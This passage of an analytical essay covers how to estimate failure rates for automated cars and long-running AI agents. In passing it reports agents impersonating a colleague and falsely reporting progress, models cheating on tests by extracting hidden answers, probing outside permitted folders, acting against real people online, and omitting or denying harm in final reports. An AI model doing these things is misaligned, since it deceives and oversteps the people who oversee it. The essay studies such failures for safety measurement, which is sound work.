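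That narrow range describes only the simulator. The road sample alone is compatible with anything from about 1.8% to 5%, and more simulation cannot narrow that. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the check is even weaker for rare failures. If the car crashes in one scenario out of a million, 500 road scenarios will almost certainly contain no crash, and a simulator in which cars never crash would match those results perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and development, and they leave how to combine these with test results to future work.

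Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car, because a simulator that is accurate for one version of the driving software may be wrong for the next. A new version might, once in 100 million cases, do something odd that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. If the old version never did this, the developer had no reason to model how people would react. This objection to relying on simulation is strong after a change to the planning software, but weaker after one that barely affects how the car behaves around other drivers.

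Simulators can also overstate the risk of crashes. Norden and colleagues used one that did not model radar, which most cars with OpenPilot had at the time, so real cars might have avoided some of the simulated crashes. Zhao and colleagues point out that such false alarms may be tolerable, whereas a hazard missing from the simulator can be catastrophic.

### Situations nobody put in the model

Importance sampling is correct on average only if every situation that could cause a crash has some chance of being sampled. Neither importance sampling nor splitting can find a crash in a situation the simulator cannot produce. Norden and colleagues say that no search method can correct for a poor simulation, and they recommend real driving to confirm the results.

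The rule of three shows how much real driving that might take. Suppose a simulator is perfect for everything it contains, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the situations it omits cause fewer deaths per mile than human drivers did in 2013. Without other evidence, she needs 275 million real miles without a death from an omitted situation, the same distance she would need with no simulator. She would need fewer miles to test for injuries or minor crashes. She could also rely on a backup claim, such as that an independent emergency brake works in all the omitted situations.

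### Do near misses and crashes have the same causes?

Extending a curve from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are extreme cases of the same events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted this in 2017, when they criticised the use of disengagements to measure safety. They expected the link between "almost an accident" and an accident to break down in difficult, rare cases.

Extrapolating from near misses to crashes should work well for a car that brakes slightly late when others cut in, because its many near misses and few crashes have the same cause. Suppose the same car also fails to detect a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 10 million miles and drives into it at full speed. A million miles of driving data would have a 90% chance of containing no such case, and a curve fitted to the late-braking near misses would not reveal the problem. The estimated crash rate would be only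 slightly wrong, at 1.0 instead of 1.1 per million miles, but the estimate of deaths could be badly wrong because the full-speed crashes are much more likely to kill.

Time to collision doesn't measure how bad a crash would be. Two cars can be one second from colliding at walking pace or at motorway speed. Some researchers fit separate curves for different types of crash, or add a measure of severity, but each split leaves fewer conflicts per curve. Liu and colleagues could do neither, because their crash records did not give the type of crash and were too few to divide by severity. Their check is also based on human drivers, who may crash for different reasons than automated cars do.

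## What should be counted for a long-running software agent?

Scanlon and colleagues catalogued nearly 20 studies from the past decade that compare automated cars with a benchmark, and all of them measured exposure in miles. Evaluations of software agents have no common unit. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found 17 different units, from a single tool call to a minute of clock time. Readers therefore often cannot compare failure rates across evaluations.

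### Runs that fail, finish or run out of time

An agent consists of an AI model and a harness, the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The harness carries out each action the model chooses, usually a call to a tool such as a web browser or a command line. Each pass through the loop is one step, and the run ends when the agent finishes, gives up, or reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

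*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then download it and start a server. It was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of finding Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply.

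A tester estimates the hazard at a given step by dividing the number of runs that fail at that step by the number that reached it. Suppose she starts 1,000 runs, 400 are still going at step 200, and 2 of those fail there. The estimated hazard is 2 in 400, or 0.5%. Dividing by all 1,000 runs would give 0.2%, which is too low because the other 600 had already ended and could not fail at step 200.

Runs that reach the limit without a failure are censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, recorded the first step at which an agent claimed a reward it should have waited for, and stopped every run at step 20. An agent that had not claimed the reward by then counts as having held out for 20 steps, but we don't know whether it would have claimed it later.

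Bouke found that 79 of 102 evaluations did not separate runs that exhausted their budget from runs that failed. If 10 runs out of 100 end in an unsafe act and 40 run out of steps, such an evaluation reports a failure rate of 50%, and readers cannot tell that 10% of runs ended in an unsafe act.

Censoring a run, or stopping it before it fails, is harmless only if the tester sets the limit in advance. If a supervisor stops the runs that look suspicious, she removes the ones most likely to fail next, which makes the agent look safer than it is. Test drivers have the same effect on an automated car's crash record when they take over.

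Finishing a task also ends the exposure. In Bouke's example, an agent has a 1% chance at each attempt of completing its task and a 1% chance of overstepping its authorised limits. Within ten attempts, 9% of runs overstep. If both chances are 10%, 45% of runs do. An agent that can neither complete its task nor stop will eventually overstep if its hazard stays above zero. Six of the 22 real incidents that Bouke audited involved tasks that the agents could not complete within their limits. In an experiment with contradictory programming tasks, GPT-5 cheated in 54% of cases, but in only 9% when it could flag the task for a human. A hazard estimate therefore applies to an agent in a particular setting, much as a car's failure rate applies to a particular operational design domain.

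### Choosing a unit

No candidate for agents fully meets the insurers' test, that a unit of exposure should be proportional to expected loss and cheap to verify.

| Unit | Advantage | Why expected loss is not proportional to it |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Matches the agent's loop and the definition of hazard | Reading a file and deleting a database both count as one |
| Tool call | Leaves out steps in which the agent only writes text | One call can run a script that changes thousands of files |
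| Token (a word or part of a word) | Providers already count tokens for billing | Long reasoning uses many tokens without changing anything |
| Hour | Has the same meaning for every system | A faster model does more in an hour, and waiting counts too |
| Task | Matches what the user asked for | One task may take 5 steps and another 5,000 |
| Opportunity to do harm | Comes closest to expected loss | Somebody has to define and recognise the opportunities |

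The choice of what to count can greatly change the rate. The agent that renamed its account took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming the account and messaging the wrong colleague, changed anything outside the agent. If the renaming counts as one unsafe act, the rate is about 1% per action and 50% per external change.

The number of steps also depends on how well the agent works. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task of 20 operations to 80. If the agent commits one unsafe act in either case, the longer run has a quarter of the failure rate per step. It is also harder to verify what counts as a step than what counts as a mile. A second reader independently checked 30 of the evaluations in Bouke's audit and agreed with the first reader on the unit in only half of them.

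Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, apply the design of long-term medical studies to agents. They measure exposure in completed tasks, because a fast and a slow model do different amounts of work in the same hour. Counting tasks works in their study because every agent goes through the same tasks. In ordinary use, a customer who gives an agent longer tasks will see more failures per task even if the agent has not changed.

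The strongest case for counting opportunities comes from experiments that create them. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted four kinds of everyday hazard in the simulated apps that agents were using. One was a message in which somebody other than the user asked for a change to the task. Another was an error that left it unclear whether an action, such as buying a ticket, had gone through. With all four present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%, although the instructions and the correct result stayed the same. The researchers also recorded how often the text of each hazard reached the agent, since an agent that never opens a message cannot be misled by it. In another experiment, which Bouke cites, agents lost control in 55% of runs when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity for harm, compared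 with 0% to 9% in the three conditions where one or both were absent.

A tester can count hazards she planted herself. Hazards in ordinary use are harder to count, because somebody has to recognise them in the logs and agents can create their own opportunities for failure, as the one with administrator rights did. For most purposes the step seems the best base unit, if the tester also records which steps could change something outside the agent by sending, paying, publishing or deleting. She could then calculate separate rates for those steps, much as Waymo's researchers weight miles by district.

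### The rule of three for steps

If a tester observes 3 million steps without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is one failure per million steps. At this rate, a run of 10,000 steps has a 1% chance of containing a failure, and a company that starts 1,000 such runs a day could have ten failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure in 10,000 runs of this length, the tester would need 300 million steps without a failure.

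She gets the same answer by counting runs. Three million steps make 300 runs of 10,000 steps, and by the rule of three, 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1% per run. Counting steps therefore adds no evidence when all the runs have the length she cares about. It helps only when she wants to combine runs of different lengths or draw conclusions about longer runs than she has observed, and both require her to assume a constant hazard.

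### Steps are not independent miles

A shared context links the steps of a run, so their outcomes tend to be alike, as the answers of neighbours from one village do in a survey. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of steps in a run, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two steps in the same run. For 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The million steps then give as much information about the failure rate as about 91,000 independent steps. If none of them failed, the upper bound would rise from 3 to 33 failures per million steps.

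A correlation of 0.01 between step failures is large compared with the chance of a rare failure. If one step fails, each other step in the same run has roughly a 1% chance of failing too. In a run of about 1,000 steps, a typical failure would therefore have about ten others alongside it.

The calculation is approximate because it treats every pair of steps in a run as equally correlated, although neighbouring steps are probably more alike than distant ones. The formula also describes how much an estimated rate varies, so using it to adjust a bound from a record without failures is a rough shortcut. The tester can't estimate the correlation ρ from such a record and has to get it from another source, such as data on more common errors.

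An evaluator who only wants to know what share of runs contain a failure can count runs instead of steps. If a thousand independent runs have no failures, that share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, however strongly the steps within a run are correlated. The correlation then affects only how much harm a failed run does.

Data on real agents suggest that failures cluster strongly. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 agents, built on nine models, the same 18 tasks each. They counted "probing", which included opening files outside the task folder and attempting actions that the environment blocked. Agents probed in 641 of the 3,600 tasks, or 18%. If every task had the same independent chance of probing, about 97% of the agents would have probed at least once, but only 36% did. These figures imply a correlation of at least 0.35 between tasks by the same agent, part of which comes from differences between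 the models. At a correlation of 0.35, the design effect is about 7, so the 3,600 tasks give about as much information as 520 independent ones.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found similar clustering in July 2026, when agents in one of its cyber security tests acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions in 122 runs of the test with several models. If the actions had been independent, about 18 runs would have had at least one, but only 10 did.

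Separate runs can also be correlated, because copies of one model share its faults. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of overstepping its limits, the chance that at least one does is about 63% if the agents are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

### A million steps in short runs

A tester who runs 20,000 episodes of 50 steps also collects a million steps. If none fails and the hazard is constant, she can conclude that at most 1.5% of 5,000-step runs would fail. But she has never observed an agent beyond step 50, so she has no evidence about step 5,000.

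Only long runs can show whether the hazard stays constant. An agent might never fail in its first 1,000 steps and then, as its context fills with old results, fail once in 1,000 steps on average. All 20,000 episodes would finish without a failure, yet 98% of 5,000-step runs would fail. If the tester had instead done 200 runs of 5,000 steps, about 196 would have failed, and the test would have taken at most the same million steps.

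Published tests are mostly short. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 runs that it describes as long. They averaged 28 steps on software bugs, 33 on command-line tasks and 10 on scientific problems. The longest had about 200 steps, and all the runs together had about 78,000. In Bouke's audit, 26 evaluations had released at least some step-by-step records, and the highest turn limit any of them stated was 150.

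### What counts as a failure

A tester should count an agent's task errors separately from its unsafe acts. A task error is a wrong or missing result, while an unsafe act is something the agent was not authorised to do, whatever the result. For example, an agent that sends a badly formed request and corrects it has made a harmless error, but one that discloses private data while solving the task perfectly has committed an unsafe act. Lia and Roy Dipta therefore graded each run once for success and once for seven kinds of misconduct, and a run could pass the first check and fail the second.

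Blocked attempts also complicate the count. If an agent tries to open a forbidden file and the system refuses, no harm follows, but the same attempt might succeed elsewhere. Bouke treats the hazard of an unsafe act as the probability that the agent tries it multiplied by the probability that the environment lets it succeed. In one study in the audit, agents using one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. Blocked attempts resemble near misses on the road, and they are more common than the harm itself. Only 23 of the 102 evaluations even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

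The scoring rule can matter more than the sample size. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

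| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. It lies far outside the lowest one's confidence interval, which accounts for chance but not for the choice of rule for handling cheating attempts. Discarding those attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, and METR considers none of the figures robust. Its test suite also has few tasks of the relevant length, with only 5 of 228 designed for 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A time horizon measures ability, not safety, but safety counts also depend on how cheating is handled. Someone counting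 unsafe acts would count the cheating even if the agent solved the task.

Testers also have to decide which part of the system caused a failure. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A customer would rightly count these as product failures, but they are not errors of judgement by the model.

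It may be unclear at which step a run failed, even when everyone agrees that it did. Wang and colleagues could compare their own dating with human labels in 88 failed runs, and the two agreed to within one step in only 59% of them. Errors typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run and became visible much later. If a tester dates failures by their symptoms, the hazard will seem to rise late in the run even if most of the errors occurred early.

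### Failures that nobody detects

An agent's unsafe act can be harder to notice than a car crash because it may leave only a line in a long log. If a detector catches a share d of all failures, the upper bound on the failure rate per step after n steps without a detected failure is 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n. A detector that catches half of the failures doubles the bound.

An agent's own report is a poor way to detect failures. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated reported incidents and checked what the agents had done. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. A tester who relied on Gemini's final messages would have found at most 43% of the harmful sessions. At that detection rate, 3 million steps with no detected failures would support an upper bound of 2.3 failures per million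 steps, not 1. This correction assumes that the final messages miss the same share of failures in ordinary use, which is doubtful if some agents conceal the most serious acts.

### A million steps with an answer key

Estimating a failure rate per step works well in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, a 2025 study by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. The researchers made each move a separate call to an AI model, which received the strategy, the disks' current positions and the previous move.

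They estimated the error rate on a random sample of 10,000 steps before attempting the whole puzzle. They knew the correct input and move for every step in advance, so they could test step 700,000 without running the steps before it, and a program could check the answer. Each call saw only the current position, so no context built up from one step to the next. The error rate remained stable as they lengthened the solution by adding disks.

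The model erred roughly once in 1,000 steps, so a single attempt at the full puzzle would have contained about 1,000 errors. Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each move several times, until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If errors are independent across votes, a wrong move wins about once in a billion steps, so the whole solution has a 0.1% chance of containing any error. The system solved the puzzle without a mistake.

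That result shows only that the error rate per step is below about 3 in a million. The figure of one in a billion assumes that the votes are independent, the same assumption that Butler and Finelli questioned for programs that vote on each output. The votes were not exactly independent here either. A few steps had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

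An ordinary agent offers none of these advantages. Its context at step 700 depends on everything it did before, so a tester has to run the first 699 steps to get there. The tester usually also has no list of correct actions to compare with the agent's choice.

### Fast steps and slow judges

Agents accumulate exposure much faster than cars. At the pace of the agent that renamed its account, 1,000 agents running in parallel would take 3 million steps in about 11 hours. One reviewer spending half a minute on each step would need 25,000 hours to read them all, which is more than 12 years of full-time work. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would also need about 12 years to drive 275 million miles.

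Reviewers can read a random sample of steps, but only the steps they check count as failure-free. If they check 1% of the 3 million steps and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000 steps. At that rate, 63% of runs with 10,000 steps would contain a failure.

AI models can do some of the reading, but they also have limits. Wang and colleagues had a model read each run from beginning to end, and it completed 96 of 203 within their budget. They had already excluded the seven longest because "nobody, human or model, reads those in one pass". The longest runs contain the evidence about late steps.

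Automatic rules take less work, but someone has to check them too. Jiang and Colditz scored their logs with fixed rules, and in a data-analysis study of 2,120 tasks, a human reviewer checked a random sample of 50. Even if such a sample contains no mistakes, the rules could be wrong in up to about 6% of tasks. That uncertainty is acceptable for counting wrong or missing answers, which occurred in 30% of the tasks, but far too large for counting an unsafe act that occurs once in a million steps.

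## Does an agent's failure rate stay the same through a long run?

If an agent's failure rate stays constant through a run, a tester can pool the steps of short runs to predict how often long runs will fail. The prediction will be too optimistic if the rate rises during a run and too pessimistic if it falls. Researchers have argued for all three possibilities, mostly from data METR collected to measure how long a task an AI agent can complete.

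### METR's time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software, that take a skilled person anywhere from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for 21 others. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored every attempt as a success or a failure. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve:

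P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For agents to succeed 80% of the time, tasks had to be 4 to 6 times shorter. Kwa and colleagues thought their data were too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates such as 95%.

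These data show whether an attempt succeeded, but not the step at which it went wrong. They also measure a task's length by how long it takes a person, and an agent may need only a few minutes for an hour-long task. Anyone who wants the hazard has to infer it from the shape of the curve.

### A half-life for agents

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does, and the time horizon is its half-life:

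P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord wanted to explain why an agent that can do a day's work cannot do two days' work by repeating the process. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. One would expect this if a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent must get every one right, with little ability to recover from a mistake.

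If the failure rate is constant, high reliability requires very short tasks. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 19 minutes, 90% on tasks of 9 minutes, 99% on tasks of 52 seconds and 99.9% on tasks of 5 seconds. Each further nine of reliability divides the task length by ten. Time horizons were doubling every seven months when Ord wrote, so he calculated that each extra nine would take about two more years. METR (2026) later estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would shorten that to about 14 months.

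The proposal fitted the data reasonably well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. If its hazard were constant, its 80% horizon would be 19 minutes. METR measured 15, and the difference is within the margin of error. Overall, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's, though it has one adjustable number per agent and METR's has two.

A constant hazard rate fitted people less well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord thought this might be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, or because the human data combined people of different ability.

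### Ord changes his mind

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the proposal. Another researcher had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers often use for the lifetimes of machine parts:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k)

The scale λ sets how long tasks can be before failure becomes likely, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes as a task goes on. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as in a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was significantly below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a larger λ but much the same k.

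The table shows what this does to the success rate of an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Human time for the task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Shape fitted to agents (k = 0.6) | Shape fitted to people (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

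With a falling hazard, the agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones than it would with a constant hazard. Ord's correction shortens its 99% horizon from 52 seconds to about 3, which is a problem for anyone who needs high reliability.

METR's curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concedes that the data are not enough to choose between them and that 99% horizons are therefore deeply uncertain.

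### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A declining pooled curve does not show that the hazard declines within any task. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a preprint from November, explains why. (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied conservative Bayesian inference for cars.)

Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. The agent's chance of failing is always 10% per hour on an easy task and 50% per hour on a hard one.

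| Length of task | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

Hard tasks account for most of the early failures, and almost all of the eight-hour successes are on easy tasks, so a tester who sees only the overall success rate would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. If she assumed a single constant hazard of 30% an hour, she would predict 6% success at eight hours, when the true rate is 22%. Demographers know the same effect from death rates, which can seem to fall in a population because its frailest members die first. Ord raised this possibility for AI agents in a 2025 footnote but did not return to it when he changed his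 mind.

Zhao proves that if tasks differ enough in difficulty, a pooled curve can seem to show a falling hazard even when the hazard rises within each task. The pooled k is only a lower limit on k within a task, so a fitted k of 0.6 is consistent with a falling, constant or rising hazard within a task.

A constant hazard within each task remains possible on METR's curve if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, so their summary figures cannot show whether the failure rate rises or falls during a run.

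### What repeated runs add

A tester can learn more by having the agent attempt each task several times. In the example, the agent succeeds in both of two attempts on 81% of easy one-hour tasks and 25% of hard ones, or 53% overall. This equals its success rate for a single attempt at the two-hour tasks. Under a constant hazard, two one-hour attempts carry the same risk as one two-hour attempt, whether the task is easy or hard.

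If the hazard rises during a task, a two-hour attempt is riskier than two one-hour attempts, because its second hour is more dangerous than its first. Two one-hour successes are then as likely as one success at some length below two hours. Under Zhao's Weibull model, the equivalent length is 2^(1/k) hours, which is 1.4 hours for k = 2 and four hours for k = 0.5. Comparing success rates at the two lengths therefore gives an estimate of 1/k, which is below 1 for a rising hazard and above 1 for a falling one.

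Repeated attempts at the same task show how much of an agent's failure is due to chance and how much to the task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites a test of customer-service tasks in which the older GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of single attempts and passed all eight attempts 25% of the time. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, it would have passed all eight only 2% of the time. METR's data show a similar pattern. According to Zhao, an agent's runs of the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% predicted for independent runs.

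### What METR's repeated runs show

Zhao applied the method to two public sets of METR's results, an older one with 41,629 runs of 170 tasks and a newer one with 24,008 runs of 228 tasks. The sets share 155 tasks, so they are not independent checks.

No model in either set had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For the five strongest models in the older set, the estimates ranged from 0.24 to 0.43 and every interval lay below 1, which points to a rising hazard. In the newer set, the same comparison was possible for five strong models, and three had intervals below 1. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten strong models in the newer set had an interval below 1.

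The estimates for the older set imply a very steep rise. GPT-5's was 0.30, so doubling the length of a task would multiply its accumulated risk by about ten. If the model completed a task 90% of the time, it would complete one twice as long 36% of the time, compared with 81% under a constant hazard. This steep rise may reflect differences between the tasks more than errors building up during a run. Zhao accepts both explanations. A task that takes a person four hours may contain a difficult part that a two-hour task lacks, and an agent that cannot do that part will fail every time.

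The data are not enough to distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. Interpreting the result as a change within a run requires assuming that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that continues for another two hours. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption and says it cannot be tested with METR's data.

The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If a model gives nearly the same answers each time, or a fault in the test equipment spoils several runs at once, the outcomes will agree too often and the hazard will seem to rise. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs from different batches, which started more than an hour apart, but this does not help when the similarity persists across batches.

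Another assumption is that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. This is doubtful because METR took its shortest tasks from a different collection than its longer ones, but the results changed little when Zhao left out the shortest tasks.

The human times are uncertain too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR had to use an expert's value for 29% of its 228 tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but change the doubling time by less than 10%. Random errors in the human times usually make a rising hazard harder to detect, so they are unlikely to have created Zhao's result, but errors that depend on task length could have.

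Taken together, these results undermine Ord's argument for a falling hazard more than they support a rising one.

### Human time as a measure of exposure

A hazard per minute of human time only makes sense if each extra minute adds a similar amount of risk. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by using AI models' results to estimate how difficult each task was for them. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending an agent's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

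The tasks in the flat stretch seem to differ in length for reasons that affect people but not AI models, such as how much text there is to read or type. If human time measured exposure, the flat stretch would instead mean that agents run almost no additional risk between the 2nd and the 30th minute, which seems less likely.

*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* describes an alternative model without a hazard. It treats an attempt as a game between agent and task, with the task's length as its difficulty rating, like a chess player's rating. Under this model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a three-hour task 1/(1 + 3) = 25% of the time, compared with 12.5% under a constant hazard. The model fits METR's data about as well, but if it is right, the success curve contains no information about what happens during a run.

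Longer tasks alone would not solve this problem. METR revised its measurements in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. The new tasks extend the range over which agents can be compared, but measuring drift requires the same task at several lengths.

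### Tasks whose length the tester can set

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) comes closer to this design, with 10,664 runs by nine models on artificial tasks of adjustable length. In one task, the agent has to follow a hidden chain of 2, 4, 8 or 16 links, and can find the next link only by inspecting the current one. Seven of the nine models always reached the end of a two-link chain, but the best success rate at 16 links was 33%.

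Three models still succeeded more than a fifth of the time at eight links. If the failure rate per link were constant, their success rate at 16 links would be the square of their rate at eight.

| Model | Success at 8 links | Predicted at 16 links with a constant hazard | Observed at 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87% | 76% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 45% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67% | 45% | 27% |

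All three did worse than predicted. The percentages are consistent with only 15 runs per cell, so DeepSeek's shortfall could be chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the other two. These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, and following a chain of links is much simpler than real work. The result shows that a hazard can rise sharply, but it doesn't show that this is usual. Across all four kinds of task, a constant hazard fit the results better than a sudden drop or a straight-line decline in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

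Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But a hazard is the risk of an agent's first failure, and these averages include steps taken after it has already gone wrong. Suppose an agent has a constant 3% chance of going wrong at each of 30 steps and never recovers. Its average accuracy would fall from 85% in the first ten steps to 46% in the last ten, even though the hazard stayed the same. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also unreliable. At the measured reliability of 0.61 per step, the constant-hazard formula gives 2% success over eight steps, but the paper gives 42%.

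Mittal's comparison of contexts is more useful. Mittal shortened the context in some runs while keeping the number of operations the same. In those runs, each doubling of the number of operations halved the odds of success, compared with a reduction of about 36% with the full history. In these tasks, at least, removing the agent's earlier work did more harm than keeping it. This is evidence against the common explanation that the hazard rises because the context fills up with old material and the model loses track of what matters.

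The larger study by Khanal and colleagues has a design more like METR's. They ran ten open-source models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, with three attempts per task and two kinds of harness, totaling 23,392 runs. They divided the tasks into four groups by how long a human would take, from under five minutes to over two hours. In software, the average score for partly or fully completed tasks fell from 0.90 in the shortest group to 0.44 in the longest. In document processing, it barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71.

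Khanal and colleagues describe the decline as faster than linear in the complexity of the task, but this does not establish a rising hazard. With a constant hazard per minute, an agent that succeeded on 90% of five-minute tasks would succeed on only 8% of two-hour tasks. The scores of 0.44 and 0.71 measure partial credit rather than success rates, so they cannot be compared directly with that prediction. The longer groups also contain different tasks, so difficulty may differ for reasons other than length. The contrast between software and documents does suggest that a tester should not assume a hazard measured on one kind of work applies to another.

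Khanal and colleagues also looked for what they call meltdowns, in which an agent starts to use its tools in a disorganised way. Their detector measures the variety of tool calls over a five-step window and flags a sudden increase. The most capable models had the highest meltdown rates, up to 19%, which they attribute to more ambitious strategies. A detector of this kind would miss an agent that keeps repeating the same action, like the one that spent 81 turns waiting for a reply from a colleague it had never contacted.

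### When do errors enter?

In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and it typically took another 67% of the run to become visible. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error.

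An early median does not by itself show that the hazard is highest at the start. A constant hazard would produce the same median if about 98% of runs failed, because most would fail long before the end. If only a few runs failed, a constant hazard would put the median near the middle. Wang and colleagues selected only failed runs, so their data lack the number of runs that reached each step without a fault, which is needed to calculate a hazard. They also recorded the earliest fault that led to each failure, which favours early steps, and used an AI model for the annotation.

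To find out whether errors make later errors more likely, a tester would have to insert errors deliberately. She could take runs that are going well, add a mistake at step 50 in half of them, and compare how many new mistakes follow. If agents make more new mistakes in the altered runs than in the others, errors compound. If the agents notice and repair the inserted mistake, the hazard could even fall again. Zhao recommends combining this with tasks that the tester can cut off at several lengths and repeat, which would separate the difficulty of a task from the effect of earlier errors and the ability to recover. Zhao also cites three studies that already score errors step by step or vary the length of the same task.

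### Unsafe acts may follow a different pattern

METR, Mittal, and Khanal and colleagues all measured whether agents completed their tasks. The hazard of an unsafe act need not change over a run in the same way as the hazard of failing the task. A coding agent might spend its first 200 steps reading files and its last ten publishing changes. Even if its judgement never varied, nearly all of its opportunities to harm anyone would come at the end. An agent that cannot complete its task might also become more likely to look for a forbidden shortcut the longer it tries. If it gives up early instead, it fails the task but does nothing unsafe.

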